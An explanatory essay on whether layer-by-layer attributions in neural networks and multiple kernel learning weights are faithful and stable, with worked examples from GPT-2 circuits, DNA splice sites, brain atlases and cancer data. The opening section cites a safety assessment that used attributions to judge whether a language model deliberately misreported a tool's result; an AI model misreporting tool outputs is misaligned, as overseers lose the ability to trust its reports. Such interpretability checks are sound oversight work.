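# How stable and faithful are layer-by-layer attributions of a network's decisions?

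## What it means to attribute a decision to a layer or component

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so anyone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer has to work backwards from the answer. One common way to do this is attribution, which scores each part of the network by how much it contributed to the output. The parts, or components, may be whole layers, smaller units inside a layer, or single connections between units.

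Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a safety assessment that used attributions to investigate whether the model was lying. The model had reported that a tool returned 491, the correct answer, when the tool had actually returned 492. The attributions traced the 491 to a result the model had already computed while reading the question, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was not being deliberately deceptive.

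A conclusion like that depends on the scores being both faithful and stable. Scores are faithful if they match what would happen if someone changed the parts in question, and stable if they stay the same when someone repeats the analysis. These properties are easy to confuse, so after describing the parts, we use a very small example to show the difference.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, illustrates their parts as well as a newer model would. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* because a simple rule solves it: output whichever of the two names is not the subject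 of the last clause.

The model first splits the text into tokens, here roughly one per word. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for every position in the text. Each layer then adds to the stream twice. First, each attention head computes how much weight to put on each position so far, gathers information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current one. Only attention heads can carry information about "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Then the MLP block, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds its own output.

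Nothing else happens to the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put it, the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m$$

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. For the Mary and John task, the useful quantity is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. When the difference is 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

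### What a score claims

Because the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit difference also splits into a sum with one term per component. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step just before the unembedding, complicates this split slightly. If one head's term is +2, the method attributes 2 logits of Mary's lead directly to that head. This is the head's direct effect. Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads near the end of GPT-2 small have a large direct effect. Three of them copy the name "Mary" to the output. Two others lower Mary's lead, so a negative score can be a real finding.

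A head can also matter a great deal while adding almost nothing directly to either logit. Some earlier heads in the same network detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that signal to steer the copying heads away from "John". These steering heads have a small direct effect but a large total effect, because altering them and recomputing everything after them shrinks Mary's lead. An attribution score is therefore hard to use unless it is labeled with the effect it estimates.

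Attributing a decision to a component also requires a comparison. To measure what a component does, researchers replace its output with something else, such as zero or an average (ablation), or its output on a different prompt (activation patching). The component's score depends on which replacement they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) conclude from this, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, that a component's importance is a random variable. It varies with the prompt and the replacement, and most studies report an average over a finite sample of both.

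Researchers often keep only the components and connections that seem to matter, and call the result a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a small subset of the network's components and connections that still reproduces much of the whole model's behavior on a task. They acknowledge that, under this definition, the circuit depends on the method used to find it. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

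Scores like these had a predecessor in kernel methods, which were widely used before deep networks took over. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest one multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, so for (1, 2) and (3, 1) it gives 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Another, the Gaussian kernel, gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Gönen and Alpaydın (2011), in *Multiple Kernel Learning Algorithms*, surveyed methods that add several kernels together and learn a weight for each:

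$$k(x, z) = \sum_m \eta_m \, k_m(x, z)$$

Each kernel might cover a different source of data, and Gönen and Alpaydın say that when the weights η are positive, they give the relative importance of the kernels. The transformer case is closely similar, because it also involves a sum of parts, each with a number that readers interpret as its importance.

### Faithfulness

Many papers say loosely that an attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model really does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, replace this with two conditions that someone can check. The first is agreement. Use the scores alone to predict how much the logit will change under some intervention, then carry out the intervention and look. The attribution passes if the two numbers are close enough:

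$$|\Delta \ell_{\text{observed}} - \Delta \ell_{\text{predicted}}| \le \xi$$

Here ξ is a tolerance that must be fixed in advance. Suppose a head's score implies that removing the head will reduce Mary's lead by 2. If the lead drops by 1.9, the error is within a tolerance of 0.2. If the lead drops by only 0.3 because later heads make up the loss, the attribution has failed to predict the total effect, even if it was correct about the direct effect.

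The second condition is validity, which requires interventions of a kind the model was trained to handle. GPT-2 was never trained with a head's output set to zero. If doing this makes the answer worse, part of the damage may come from the missing information and part from the unfamiliar state. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads to zero, possibly because later components depend on a head's average output as a constant. They switched to replacing each output with its average.

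Taken literally, the validity condition disqualifies almost every attribution computed for an ordinary language model, since ordinary training never removes internal parts. The definition comes from a team at Guide Labs, a company whose own model trains on masked inputs and so meets the condition for removed words by design, which is a reason for some caution about adopting it whole. But *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also supports the underlying concern, reporting that altered internal states often fall outside the network's natural range across a wide range of methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless cases, where the unnatural part of the altered state lies in directions that later computation ignores, from pernicious ones, where an intervention gives the expected output through a pathway the model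 never normally uses, so the experiment confirms a false account. It seems more reasonable to treat validity as a matter of degree and assess how far each study's replacements push the network from its normal states.

Wang and colleagues, like much of the circuit literature, call a circuit faithful when it performs the task as well as the whole model does. "Sufficient" is a better word, because such a circuit can still leave out parts that the full network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested separately for completeness.

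### Stability

An attribution is stable to the extent that its scores stay the same when researchers recompute them with a new sample of prompts, reworded prompts, a different setting of the method, or a network retrained from a different random start. New prompts and settings leave the network unchanged, so a change in scores points to the method or to real variation between prompts. Retraining produces a different network, and a good attribution should change if that network works differently inside.

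Circuits are usually compared with the Jaccard index, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two of four elements, so they score 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two circuits of ten connections that have eight in common score only 0.67 (8/12), although each shares 80% of its connections with the other. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should be called stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the data. Two ten-connection circuits would have to share nine connections to reach that score. The index also counts every connection equally, so replacing one of the least important connections lowers the score as much as replacing the most important one.

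### When either part is enough

A simple example is a network with two parts, A and B, that outputs 1 if at least one of them is on and 0 if both are off. On the input of interest, both are on. If either one is switched off, the output is still 1. So {A} and {B} are each sufficient circuits, and a method that searches for the smallest circuit will return one of them. Tiny differences in the data can determine which one. If each run is independent and equally likely to return either circuit, two runs agree half the time and share nothing the other half, so the average Jaccard index is 0.5. That is far below the suggested bar, even though every circuit the method returned reproduces the behaviour.

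Even if A is enough to produce the output, the network may not depend on A, and here the output survives when A is removed. Scoring the parts by removing them one at a time does not solve the problem, because A and B each score 0 even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP block after the first layer, but could not do the task when they knocked out all of those blocks at once.

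Language models seem to contain either-or arrangements. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recovered them from the Mary and John circuit and found that the connections feeding such a gate almost always serve the same function, so they are probably interchangeable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives on a larger scale. They found one circuit in GPT-2, then searched for a second while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Each circuit picks the right name 100% of the time when all other connections are set to zero.

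GPT-2 does not behave quite like the toy network here. With the first circuit removed, the rest of GPT-2 still contains over 90% of the second, which would be enough in the toy network, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names. The 96 connections that the circuits share may be especially important, or the thousands of leftover connections may interfere with what remains of the second circuit. Because the search was designed to avoid overlap, the 4.1% overlap shows how different two sufficient circuits can be, but it is little guide to how much circuits would vary between ordinary reruns. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found structurally different circuits on ordinary reruns, and their tests suggest that these circuits compute the same thing.

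The opposite failure, an attribution that is stable but unfaithful, is easier to produce. A method that gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0 on every input will have a Jaccard index of 1 whenever it is rerun on new prompts, reworded prompts or a retrained network, yet it is wrong on an input where only B is on. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) made this point about explanations in general, noting that a system that returns the same explanation for every case is perfectly stable, however bad the explanation. Newer measures have the same limitation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) computes stability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original scores and the repeated ones. A constant score gives a Δ of 0 and therefore a perfect 1. The paper presents its index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

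Removing parts one at a time is a respectable procedure, unlike the constant method, but it can fail in the same way. On the toy network's original input, it returns 0 for both A and B on every run, so its scores are stable but useless for predicting what happens when both parts are removed.

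## Multiple kernel learning: weights read as importance, and what repeated fits showed

Researchers encountered this gap between stable and faithful scores in the 2000s with multiple kernel learning (MKL), which trains a classifier on the kind of weighted kernel sum described earlier. Each kernel usually represents something identifiable, such as a brain region or a set of genes, so people read the weights as a ranking of importance.

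### Where the weights come from

The classifier is usually a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that separates two classes with the widest margin. MKL gives it the weighted sum in place of a single kernel. The weights, written $d_m$ here, cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and training finds them together with the boundary. In the version that Schrouff, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) applied to brain scans in *Embedding Anatomical or Functional Knowledge in Whole-Brain Multiple Kernel Learning Models*, it minimises

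$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_m \frac{\|w_m\|^2}{d_m} + C \sum_i \xi_i$$

Here $w_m$ is the part of the classifier that relies on kernel $m$, and $\|w_m\|$ is its length. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far training example $i$ falls short of the margin, and $C$ sets the penalty on these shortfalls. Because $d_m$ is in the denominator, a larger weight reduces the penalty for using kernel $m$. The weights must add up to 1, so reducing the penalty for one kernel increases it for others.

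Many weights end up at zero because they must share a fixed total. For any given $w$, the split that minimizes the first term makes each $d_m$ proportional to $\|w_m\|$, and the term becomes $\frac{1}{2}(\sum_m \|w_m\|)^2$. In an ordinary SVM on the unweighted sum of the kernels, the corresponding term is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \|w_m\|^2$. Suppose one kernel has a length of 3 and a second could help a little with a length of 0.1. Adding the second kernel raises the ordinary SVM's penalty by only 0.005, so the SVM nearly always uses it. The same addition raises MKL's penalty by 0.305, and if the second kernel does not improve the fit by that much, its weight stays at exactly zero.

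Lanckriet and colleagues started the field in 2004 by showing how to learn the kernel weights and the SVM together by solving a single convex problem, which has no misleading local optima. Their method was too slow for practical use. Later researchers sped it up by requiring non-negative weights and by alternating between training an ordinary SVM and adjusting the weights. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (Kloft, Brefeld and colleagues, 2010) recounts this history and builds on earlier work to show that the main competing formulations are equivalent.

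The classifier ignores any kernel whose weight is zero. Gönen and Alpaydın explain that a positive weight multiplies the kernel's features by the square root of the weight before the SVM uses them, so a larger weight gives those features more room to affect the output. Some studies go further and read the weights as importance. *Probabilistic Inference of Biological Networks via Data Integration* (2015) treats a weight as showing how informative a data source is relative to the others. *Downregulated NPAS4 in multiple brain regions is associated with major depressive disorder* (2023) gave each gene pathway its own kernel and used the non-zero weights to identify the informative pathways.

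Schrouff and colleagues used the weights to list the brain regions that contribute to a prediction, but argued that the weights cannot explain why a region contributes. A classifier can give a region a high weight because the region is related to the answer or because it helps cancel noise in another region.

### Twelve-letter substrings in worm DNA

Rätsch, Sonnenburg and Schäfer (2006), who wanted the weights to be readable, gave an early warning in *Learning Interpretable SVMs for Biological Sequence Classification*. They trained MKL to find acceptor splice sites in the roundworm *C. elegans*. These are the places where a non-coding stretch of a gene ends and a coding stretch begins. The letters AG mark these sites but also appear in many other places, so the task was to tell real sites from decoys.

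Each kernel compared two sequences using substrings of one length, from 1 to 12. The first counted the positions where both sequences had the same letter, the second counted the positions where both had the same pair of letters, and so on. Judging by the weights after training on 100,000 sequences, substrings of length 12 and length 6 appeared highly important, and lengths 1 to 4 also appeared to play a part.

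Rätsch and colleagues did not believe the result for length 12. They thought substrings of up to six letters were more likely to matter, and called the large weight an artefact of combining kernels with very different properties. Two different sequences rarely share 12 letters at the same position, so under this kernel each sequence resembles little except itself. Adding such a kernel is close to adding a constant to each sequence's similarity with itself, which is mathematically equivalent to changing how the SVM penalises errors. The weight may therefore have reflected how much error the SVM should tolerate and had little to do with DNA.

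The test accuracy did not reveal this problem, and noticing it took knowledge of splicing. The classifier with learned weights had a ROC score of 99.67% on the test data, against 99.66% for one with a standard fixed weighting. The ROC score, also called AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random real site above a random decoy.

The results were easier to believe when the kernels resembled each other. When there was one kernel for every two positions in the sequence and the weights were averaged over ten resamples of the data, the large weights fell on regions that biologists already knew about, including the branch point, another signal used in splicing. The letters AG got a weight of zero because every real site and every decoy has them. A zero weight is correct for this task, but anyone who took the weights as a guide to what splicing needs would leave out its most recognisable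 signal.

Rätsch and colleagues also tried a separate kernel for every combination of position and length, 1,110 in all, but warned that this might overfit with only 5,000 training sequences. Longer substrings and additional positions became important in preliminary tests with more data, so the ranking depended partly on the amount of data.

### A test for reliable weights

To separate reliable weights from accidents of the sample, Rätsch and colleagues devised a test based on the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the data at hand. It works as follows:

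1. Draw many new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and run MKL on each.
2. Mark every weight that is above the average weight.
3. For each kernel, count the runs in which its weight has a mark.
4. Work out the share of all weights, over all kernels and runs, that have a mark, and add two standard deviations. The result is the highest rate that the test still puts down to chance.
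5. Call a kernel important if its count is too high for that rate at the 5% significance level.

They tried the test on artificial DNA, where they knew which positions mattered. They generated 11,000 random sequences of 50 letters and hid two seven-letter motifs in 1,000 of them, GATTACA at position 10 and AGTAGTG at position 30. They used 350 kernels, one for each combination of 50 positions and seven substring lengths, and trained on 100 resamples. They ran this with 0, 2, 4 and 5 letters of each motif replaced at random.

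At the highest noise level, the ROC score fell to 83%, but with 350 candidate kernels and 1,000 training sequences, the test still picked out only kernels at positions 10 to 16 and 30 to 36, exactly where the motifs were. With little or no noise, it detected only a three-letter match, because three of the motif's seven letters were enough to tell the classes apart. The weights therefore showed less of the true motif as the data got cleaner. They identified a part of the signal that was sufficient for classification rather than the whole signal, a limitation that circuits can also have.

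The test also treats the weights within a run as independent, but they are not fully independent when they share a fixed total. If a large weight went to a different one of five nearly identical kernels from run to run, each kernel might appear in only a fifth of the runs and fail the test, even though the classifier used one of them every time. The test also measures only stability. The weight on 12-letter substrings came from a property of the kernel itself, so it would probably recur across resamples and pass.

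### One brain, three atlases

Schrouff and colleagues varied how the brain is divided into parts, which resampling keeps fixed. A brain scan consists of voxels, small cubes with one measurement each, and an atlas groups the voxels into regions. The researchers gave each region a kernel and repeated the analysis with three atlases: AAL, which follows visible anatomy, Brodmann, which mostly follows cell structure, and the more detailed HCP atlas from the Human Connectome Project.

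The first of three tasks was to tell whether one volunteer was looking at faces or houses. The second was to tell whether a scan came from someone looking at famous or unfamiliar faces, and the third was to tell 50 people with mild or very mild dementia from 50 healthy people. The table gives the accuracy of MKL and of an ordinary SVM on the same voxels, where guessing would score 50%. It also gives the number of regions with a non-zero weight and how well the rankings agreed across folds, which are repeated fits that each leave out a different portion of the data.

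| Task | Atlas | MKL accuracy | SVM accuracy | Regions used | Agreement across folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces or houses | AAL | 98.2% | 93.1% | 14 of 116 | 0.94 |
| | Brodmann | 96.3% | 91.2% | 21 of 74 | 0.87 |
| | HCP | 100% | 94.9% | 13 of 180 | 0.94 |
| Famous or unfamiliar | AAL | 73.1% | 65.4% | 37 of 105 | 0.88 |
| | Brodmann | 75.0% | 67.3% | 33 of 69 | 0.88 |
| | HCP | 67.3% | 67.3% | 66 of 180 | 0.81 |
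| Dementia or healthy | AAL | 66.0% | 67.0% | 73 of 116 | 0.78 |
| | Brodmann | 68.0% | 70.0% | 46 of 65 | 0.89 |
| | HCP | 65.0% | 63.0% | 85 of 180 | 0.78 |

The high agreement scores partly reflect how agreement was measured. Within each fold, Schrouff and colleagues ranked the regions by weight and gave unused regions a rank of 0. They then averaged the rankings over all folds and took the cosine between each fold's ranking and that average. Cosines range from −1 to 1, and 0 usually means that two lists are unrelated. But ranks are never negative, so even unrelated rankings score well above 0. Each fold's ranking is also part of the average it is compared with, which raises the score further. Ten random orderings of 100 regions, with no region unused, would score about 0.88.

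Unused regions lower this baseline. If each of ten folds ranked 40 random regions out of 116, the score would be about 0.64, so the 0.78 for dementia with the AAL atlas is only about 0.14 above chance. The 0.94 for faces and houses is much less likely to occur by chance, because that model used only 14 of the 116 regions across all its folds. The folds also share most of their data. In the dementia task, any two training sets had about 89% of their people in common, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a new group of patients would give similar results.

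Changing the atlas had a much larger effect. Schrouff and colleagues compared the weights voxel by voxel wherever two atlases overlapped. The maps correlated at 0.35 to 0.54 for faces and houses, 0.35 to 0.46 for dementia, and only 0.16 to 0.28 for famous faces. The 0.16 is better set aside because it involves the HCP model, whose accuracy was not significantly better than chance. But the AAL and Brodmann models for the same task both did significantly better than chance, with accuracies within two points of each other, and their maps correlated at 0.17.

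All of these correlations are statistically significant, but in maps with so many voxels even a weak correlation can be. The AAL and HCP models of faces and houses were 98% and 100% accurate, but their maps had a correlation of 0.35, which means that one map accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other.

The rankings of individual regions also changed a lot between atlases. The fusiform gyrus is involved in recognising faces, and the AAL atlas's two fusiform regions alone are enough to reach 99.5% accuracy. Yet the HCP model reached 100% accuracy without selecting the fusiform face area. It relied most on a neighbouring visual region, which the atlases divide differently. In the dementia task, the hippocampus, which is central to memory, ranked near the top in the HCP model but in the bottom third in the Brodmann model, the most accurate of the three. Schrouff and colleagues suggest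 that MKL may have ranked the hippocampus low because other regions carried correlated information.

A new atlas is admittedly a bigger change than a new sample. The atlases cover somewhat different voxels, and Schrouff and colleagues expected the selected regions to differ. But a reader of such a map wants to know where in the brain the information is, and that does not depend on the atlas's region borders.

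### Sparse weights against a plain sum

Using the weights usually did not improve predictions compared with simply adding the kernels up, although it should have if the weights identified the kernels that matter. Kloft and Blanchard (2018), in *The Local Rademacher Complexity of ℓp-Norm Multiple Kernel Learning*, review evidence that sparse MKL rarely helps in practice and often performs worse than an ordinary SVM on the unweighted sum. They mention a 2009 talk by Corinna Cortes, "Can learning kernels help performance?"

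The faces-and-houses results above show the opposite, but the two methods' kernels were not treated the same way. Schrouff and colleagues rescaled each region's kernel for MKL, to give small and large regions an equal chance, but did not rescale the SVM's single kernel.

Kloft and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between sparse MKL and a plain sum of kernels when they predicted which yeast enzymes work together. Their three kernels used gene activity, location in the cell and evolutionary history. The plain sum had an AUC of 82.9%, while sparse MKL had 75.1%, barely better than the best single kernel at 73.4%. The three sources seem to have held different information, so reducing the weight on any of them made the predictions worse.

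Their remedy was to change the budget. Instead of fixing the sum of the weights, they limited the sum of the weights raised to a power $p$:

$$\Big(\sum_m d_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le 1$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives sparse MKL. As $p$ grows, the weights become more equal, and in the limit they are all the same, which gives the plain sum. For any $p$ above 1, weak kernels get small weights instead of zeros. On the enzymes, accuracy rose steadily with $p$ but never passed the plain sum. On a second problem, finding where genes start, $p = 2$ did best, beating both the plain sum and sparse MKL for training sets of up to 20,000 examples.

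The gene-start experiment also shows that stable weights can mislead. Sparse MKL consistently put its weight on the best of five kernels, even though the repeated runs used separate training sets, which is excellent stability by the standards of the previous section. But the plain sum was significantly more accurate at every sample size, so the kernels that sparse MKL dropped must have contained something useful. One of them, based on the physical energies of the DNA, had an AUC of 0.74 on its own and was only weakly related to the others. Its near-zero weight correctly reflected how little the sparse classifier used it, but was not a measure of how informative the kernel was.

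Sparse MKL does sometimes beat the plain sum. On four datasets about where proteins end up in a cell, its error was clearly lower, for example 8.2% against 11.9% for plants. But most of the 69 kernels came in four groups of 16, and the kernels within a group were nearly interchangeable, so dropping most of a group did little harm. The same redundancy makes it doubtful that the kernel kept from a group was special, and Kloft and colleagues warn that with strongly correlated kernels the results "may be somewhat arbitrary".

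Non-sparse weights predict better, but they don't measure importance either. The best weight for a kernel is proportional to $\|w_m\|^{2/(p+1)}$. If one kernel's part of the classifier is eight times as long as another's, its weight is eight times as large at $p = 1$, four times at $p = 2$ and twice at $p = 5$. Retraining with a new $p$ also changes the lengths. Researchers choose $p$ for accuracy, so the size of the gap between two kernels' weights depends partly on tuning.

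*Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (Binder, Nakajima and colleagues, 2018) used 32 kernels to recognise 20 kinds of object in photographs. Sparse MKL discarded 62.5% of the kernels and had an average precision of 54.6%, against 55.9% for the plain sum and 56.7% for non-sparse MKL with $p = 1.333$. For cows, the sparse version concentrated on two kernels that compare overall colour, probably because cows tend to stand on green grass. The non-sparse version favoured kernels that compare small local patterns, and was much better at recognising cows (43.1% against 36.2%). Someone using the weights to find which features identify a cow would get a different answer from each version.

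The choice of software can also affect how many kernels are kept. Gönen and Alpaydın compared two solvers for sparse MKL on a protein problem with ten kernels. One kept 8.7 kernels on average and the other 4.7. With two more kernels added, the order reversed: the first kept 7.7 of the twelve and the second 9.8, while their accuracies were within half a point of each other and of the accuracy from a plain average of the kernels. The two solvers' problems are equivalent only up to the setting of $C$, which Gönen and Alpaydın tuned separately for each. That may explain the difference, but a user who had run only one solver would still not know that the other kept a different number of kernels.

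Kloft and colleagues also checked learned weights against known ones. They made artificial data with 50 kernels and set what share of them carried the signal. Sparse MKL did best when a single kernel carried all the signal, but otherwise it was mostly worse than the alternatives, even when many of the kernels were pure noise. Going from 50 to 800 training examples greatly reduced the prediction errors, but the learned weights stayed relatively far from the true ones.

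### When the weights did hold still

The strongest case for stable kernel weights comes from cancer research. In *PIMKL*, Manica, Cadow and colleagues (2019) used gene activity from six groups of patients to predict whether breast cancer would return within five years. They built one kernel for each of 50 gene sets with a known biological function, using known interactions between the genes in each set.

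The weights from all six groups correlated positively with each other, in most cases significantly. Manica and colleagues then applied the median weight of each gene set to a seventh group, METABRIC, with 1,890 samples. The median weights predicted about as well as weights learned on METABRIC itself, and the two sets correlated at 0.72. This is a much harder test than agreement across folds, because the patients were different and the measurement technology was newer.

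Several features of the design probably helped. Manica and colleagues rescaled the kernels so that large gene sets had no built-in advantage over small ones, which removes one source of arbitrary weights. They used the same 50 kernels throughout, whereas Rätsch and colleagues had 1,110. Their solver, EasyMKL, does not require the weights to add up to 1 during training, and they divided by the sum only afterwards. This probably made the solver less likely to keep one of two similar kernels and drop the other. They also repeated cross-validation and called a gene set significant only if its weights were reliably above 1/50, the value it would have if all sets counted equally.

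So kernel weights can be stable, but it is harder to tell whether these ones are faithful. When Manica and colleagues replaced the gene sets with random collections of genes, the predictions were just as good. They take this as a sign of robustness, and note that only real gene sets allow a biological interpretation. But it also means that accurate predictions are no evidence that these particular pathways drive relapse. The successful transfer to METABRIC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because equal weights might have transferred just as well.

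The weights could also agree between groups because of the kernels rather than the disease, as seems to have happened with the weight on 12-letter substrings. A simple check would be to shuffle the relapse labels, relearn the weights in each group, and see whether they still correlate. If they did, much of the stability would come from how the gene sets are built.

Some researchers still read kernel weights as importance. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend MKL as an interpretable alternative to deep networks because, they say, the learned weights indicate which sources of information are most predictive. They suggest that doctors and biologists could examine the highlighted pathways for mechanisms of disease. They also caution that importance scores from random forests can mislead when variables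 are correlated. They don't give this warning about kernel weights, although the same problem applies to them because gene pathways often share genes.

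## Why equally accurate models can carry different weights

Overlapping gene pathways are a problem for MKL because of how it sets the weights. The formula for the best weight is short, and a model with two features is enough to show the problem.

### What a kernel weight measures

Hold the classifier fixed, so that the lengths $\|w_m\|$ in the MKL objective are just numbers. All that remains is to divide a total weight of 1 among the kernels so that the penalty $\frac{1}{2}\sum_m \|w_m\|^2/d_m$ is as small as possible. Giving kernel $m$ slightly more weight reduces the penalty at a rate of $\frac{1}{2}\|w_m\|^2/d_m^2$. At the best split this rate is the same for every kernel in use, since otherwise moving weight from one to another would help. The ratio $\|w_m\|/d_m$ is then also the same for all of them, and because the weights add up to 1,

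$$d_m = \frac{\|w_m\|}{\sum_j \|w_j\|}$$

Lengths of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. *Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2007) derives a slightly more general formula, in which the penalty can count some kernels' lengths more heavily than others.

With these weights, the penalty depends only on the sum of the lengths. We can therefore penalise that sum directly during training and compute the kernel weights afterwards. Statisticians call this method the group lasso. The ordinary lasso fits a linear model while penalising the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The group lasso does the same to whole groups of coefficients, and in MKL each group consists of one kernel's features.

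A kernel's weight is the length of its part of the classifier as a share of the total. Anything that changes this share changes the weight, even if the predictions stay the same.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the target is a number $x$, and the model has two features that are both exact copies of $x$, each with its own kernel. The prediction is $w_1 x + w_2 x$, which is exactly right whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. If neither coefficient is negative, the sum of the lengths is also 1. The splits (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all have the same error and the same penalty, so either kernel's weight can be anything from 0 to 1. The split a solver returns depends on details such as its starting point. If the copies differ by a little measurement noise, the noise determines the split, and a new sample can reverse it.

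Now suppose the second copy is in different units and equals $2x$. An exact prediction requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. Using only the first feature takes a coefficient of 1, while using only the second takes 1/2. The sum of lengths is smallest at (0, 1/2), so the second kernel gets all the weight. The predictions are the same as before, and the two features still contain the same information.

The plain sum of kernels uses a squared penalty, which gives a different answer. Among the weights that predict exactly, $w_1 = 1/5$ and $w_2 = 2/5$ minimize $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The first feature then contributes $0.2x$ to the prediction and the second $0.8x$. The second feature looks twice as important by coefficient and four times as important by contribution.

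Schrouff and colleagues and Manica and colleagues rescaled the kernels to a common size before training, which removes the effect of units. If two kernels are exact copies apart from their scale, rescaling makes them identical, and training again has no basis for preferring one over the other. There is also more than one way to define a common size. Bach reports that a popular choice, dividing each kernel by its total variance, can give poor solutions, and argues that the scaling should take the target into account.

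### When MKL finds the right kernels

When kernels are exact copies, there is no right one to find, so Bach's theory excludes this case by assuming that no kernel's features can be reproduced from the features of the others. This assumption is strong for biology, because two linear kernels violate it if their gene sets share a single gene. When it holds, there is one best predictor, which needs a specific set of kernels $J$. The question is whether MKL finds $J$ given enough data.

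MKL can fail because its penalty shrinks the relevant parts of the classifier, which makes the predictions fall short of the target. An irrelevant kernel that correlates with this shortfall can make up some of it, and MKL will use that kernel if the improvement outweighs the added penalty. Bach's condition for keeping every irrelevant kernel out is

$$\frac{1}{a_i}\left\| S_{iJ}\, S_{JJ}^{-1}\, u_J \right\| < 1 \quad \text{for every kernel } i \text{ outside } J$$

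Here $a_i$ is the weight the penalty gives to kernel $i$'s length. In standard MKL, every $a_i$ is 1. $S_{JJ}$ contains the covariances among the relevant kernels' features, and $S_{iJ}$ contains the covariances between kernel $i$'s features and those of the relevant kernels. The vector $u_J$ contains the true $w_j$ of each relevant kernel, rescaled to length $a_j$. If the condition holds and the penalty weakens at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the probability that MKL selects exactly $J$ approaches 1. If the left side is above 1 for even one irrelevant kernel, no choice of penalty strength will reliably give both the right kernels and the right predictor. The result also holds for kernels with infinitely many features, with operators in place of the matrices.

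*Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) gives an example with single features. The target is the sum of two uncorrelated features plus noise, and a third, irrelevant feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of those two. The left side of the condition is then $2\rho$, so the condition fails once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, and the lasso always includes the third feature, however much data is collected. If the second feature had a coefficient of −1 instead of 1, the two correlations would cancel and the condition would hold. Whether one can trust the selected features therefore depends on the true coefficients, which the analyst doesn't know.

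Even when the condition holds, the probability of selecting exactly the right kernels can level off below 1 as the sample grows. Bach shows that this happens if the penalty weakens in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. Two research groups using such a penalty could both have enormous samples and still report different sets of kernels.

Bach's remedy chooses each $a_m$ from the data. It first fits the plain sum of kernels with a squared penalty and records the length of each kernel's part, then runs MKL with $a_m$ equal to that length raised to a negative power. An irrelevant kernel has a length near zero in the first fit, so the second fit penalizes its use heavily. With enough data, this finds the right kernels however strongly they correlate with the others, as long as no kernel can be reproduced from the rest.

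The remedy adds another setting to choose, the strength of the penalty in the first fit. Bach warns that if it is too strong, the values of $a_m$ all come out equal and nothing is gained, and if it is too weak, the first fit may overfit. The remedy also makes the problem of units worse. For the features $x$ and $2x$, the first fit gives lengths of 1/5 and 2/5, so a power of −1 sets $a_1 = 5$ and $a_2 = 2.5$. The penalty for an exact prediction is then 5 × 1 = 5 using the first copy and 2.5 × 1/2 = 1.25 using the second. The penalty for using the larger copy was half that for the smaller one before the remedy, and is now a quarter.

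### Scoring the output instead of the weights

Rätsch and Sonnenburg, who had devised the bootstrap test for MKL weights, later joined Zien and Krämer in writing a broader critique, *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009). They argue that a feature left out of a sparse model may still be important, because a different set of features, possibly with no overlap, may predict just as well. The selection is also unstable when features are correlated. And anyone can change a weight at will, without changing any prediction, by multiplying the feature by a constant and dividing its weight by the same constant. They think MKL only moves these problems from single features to groups.

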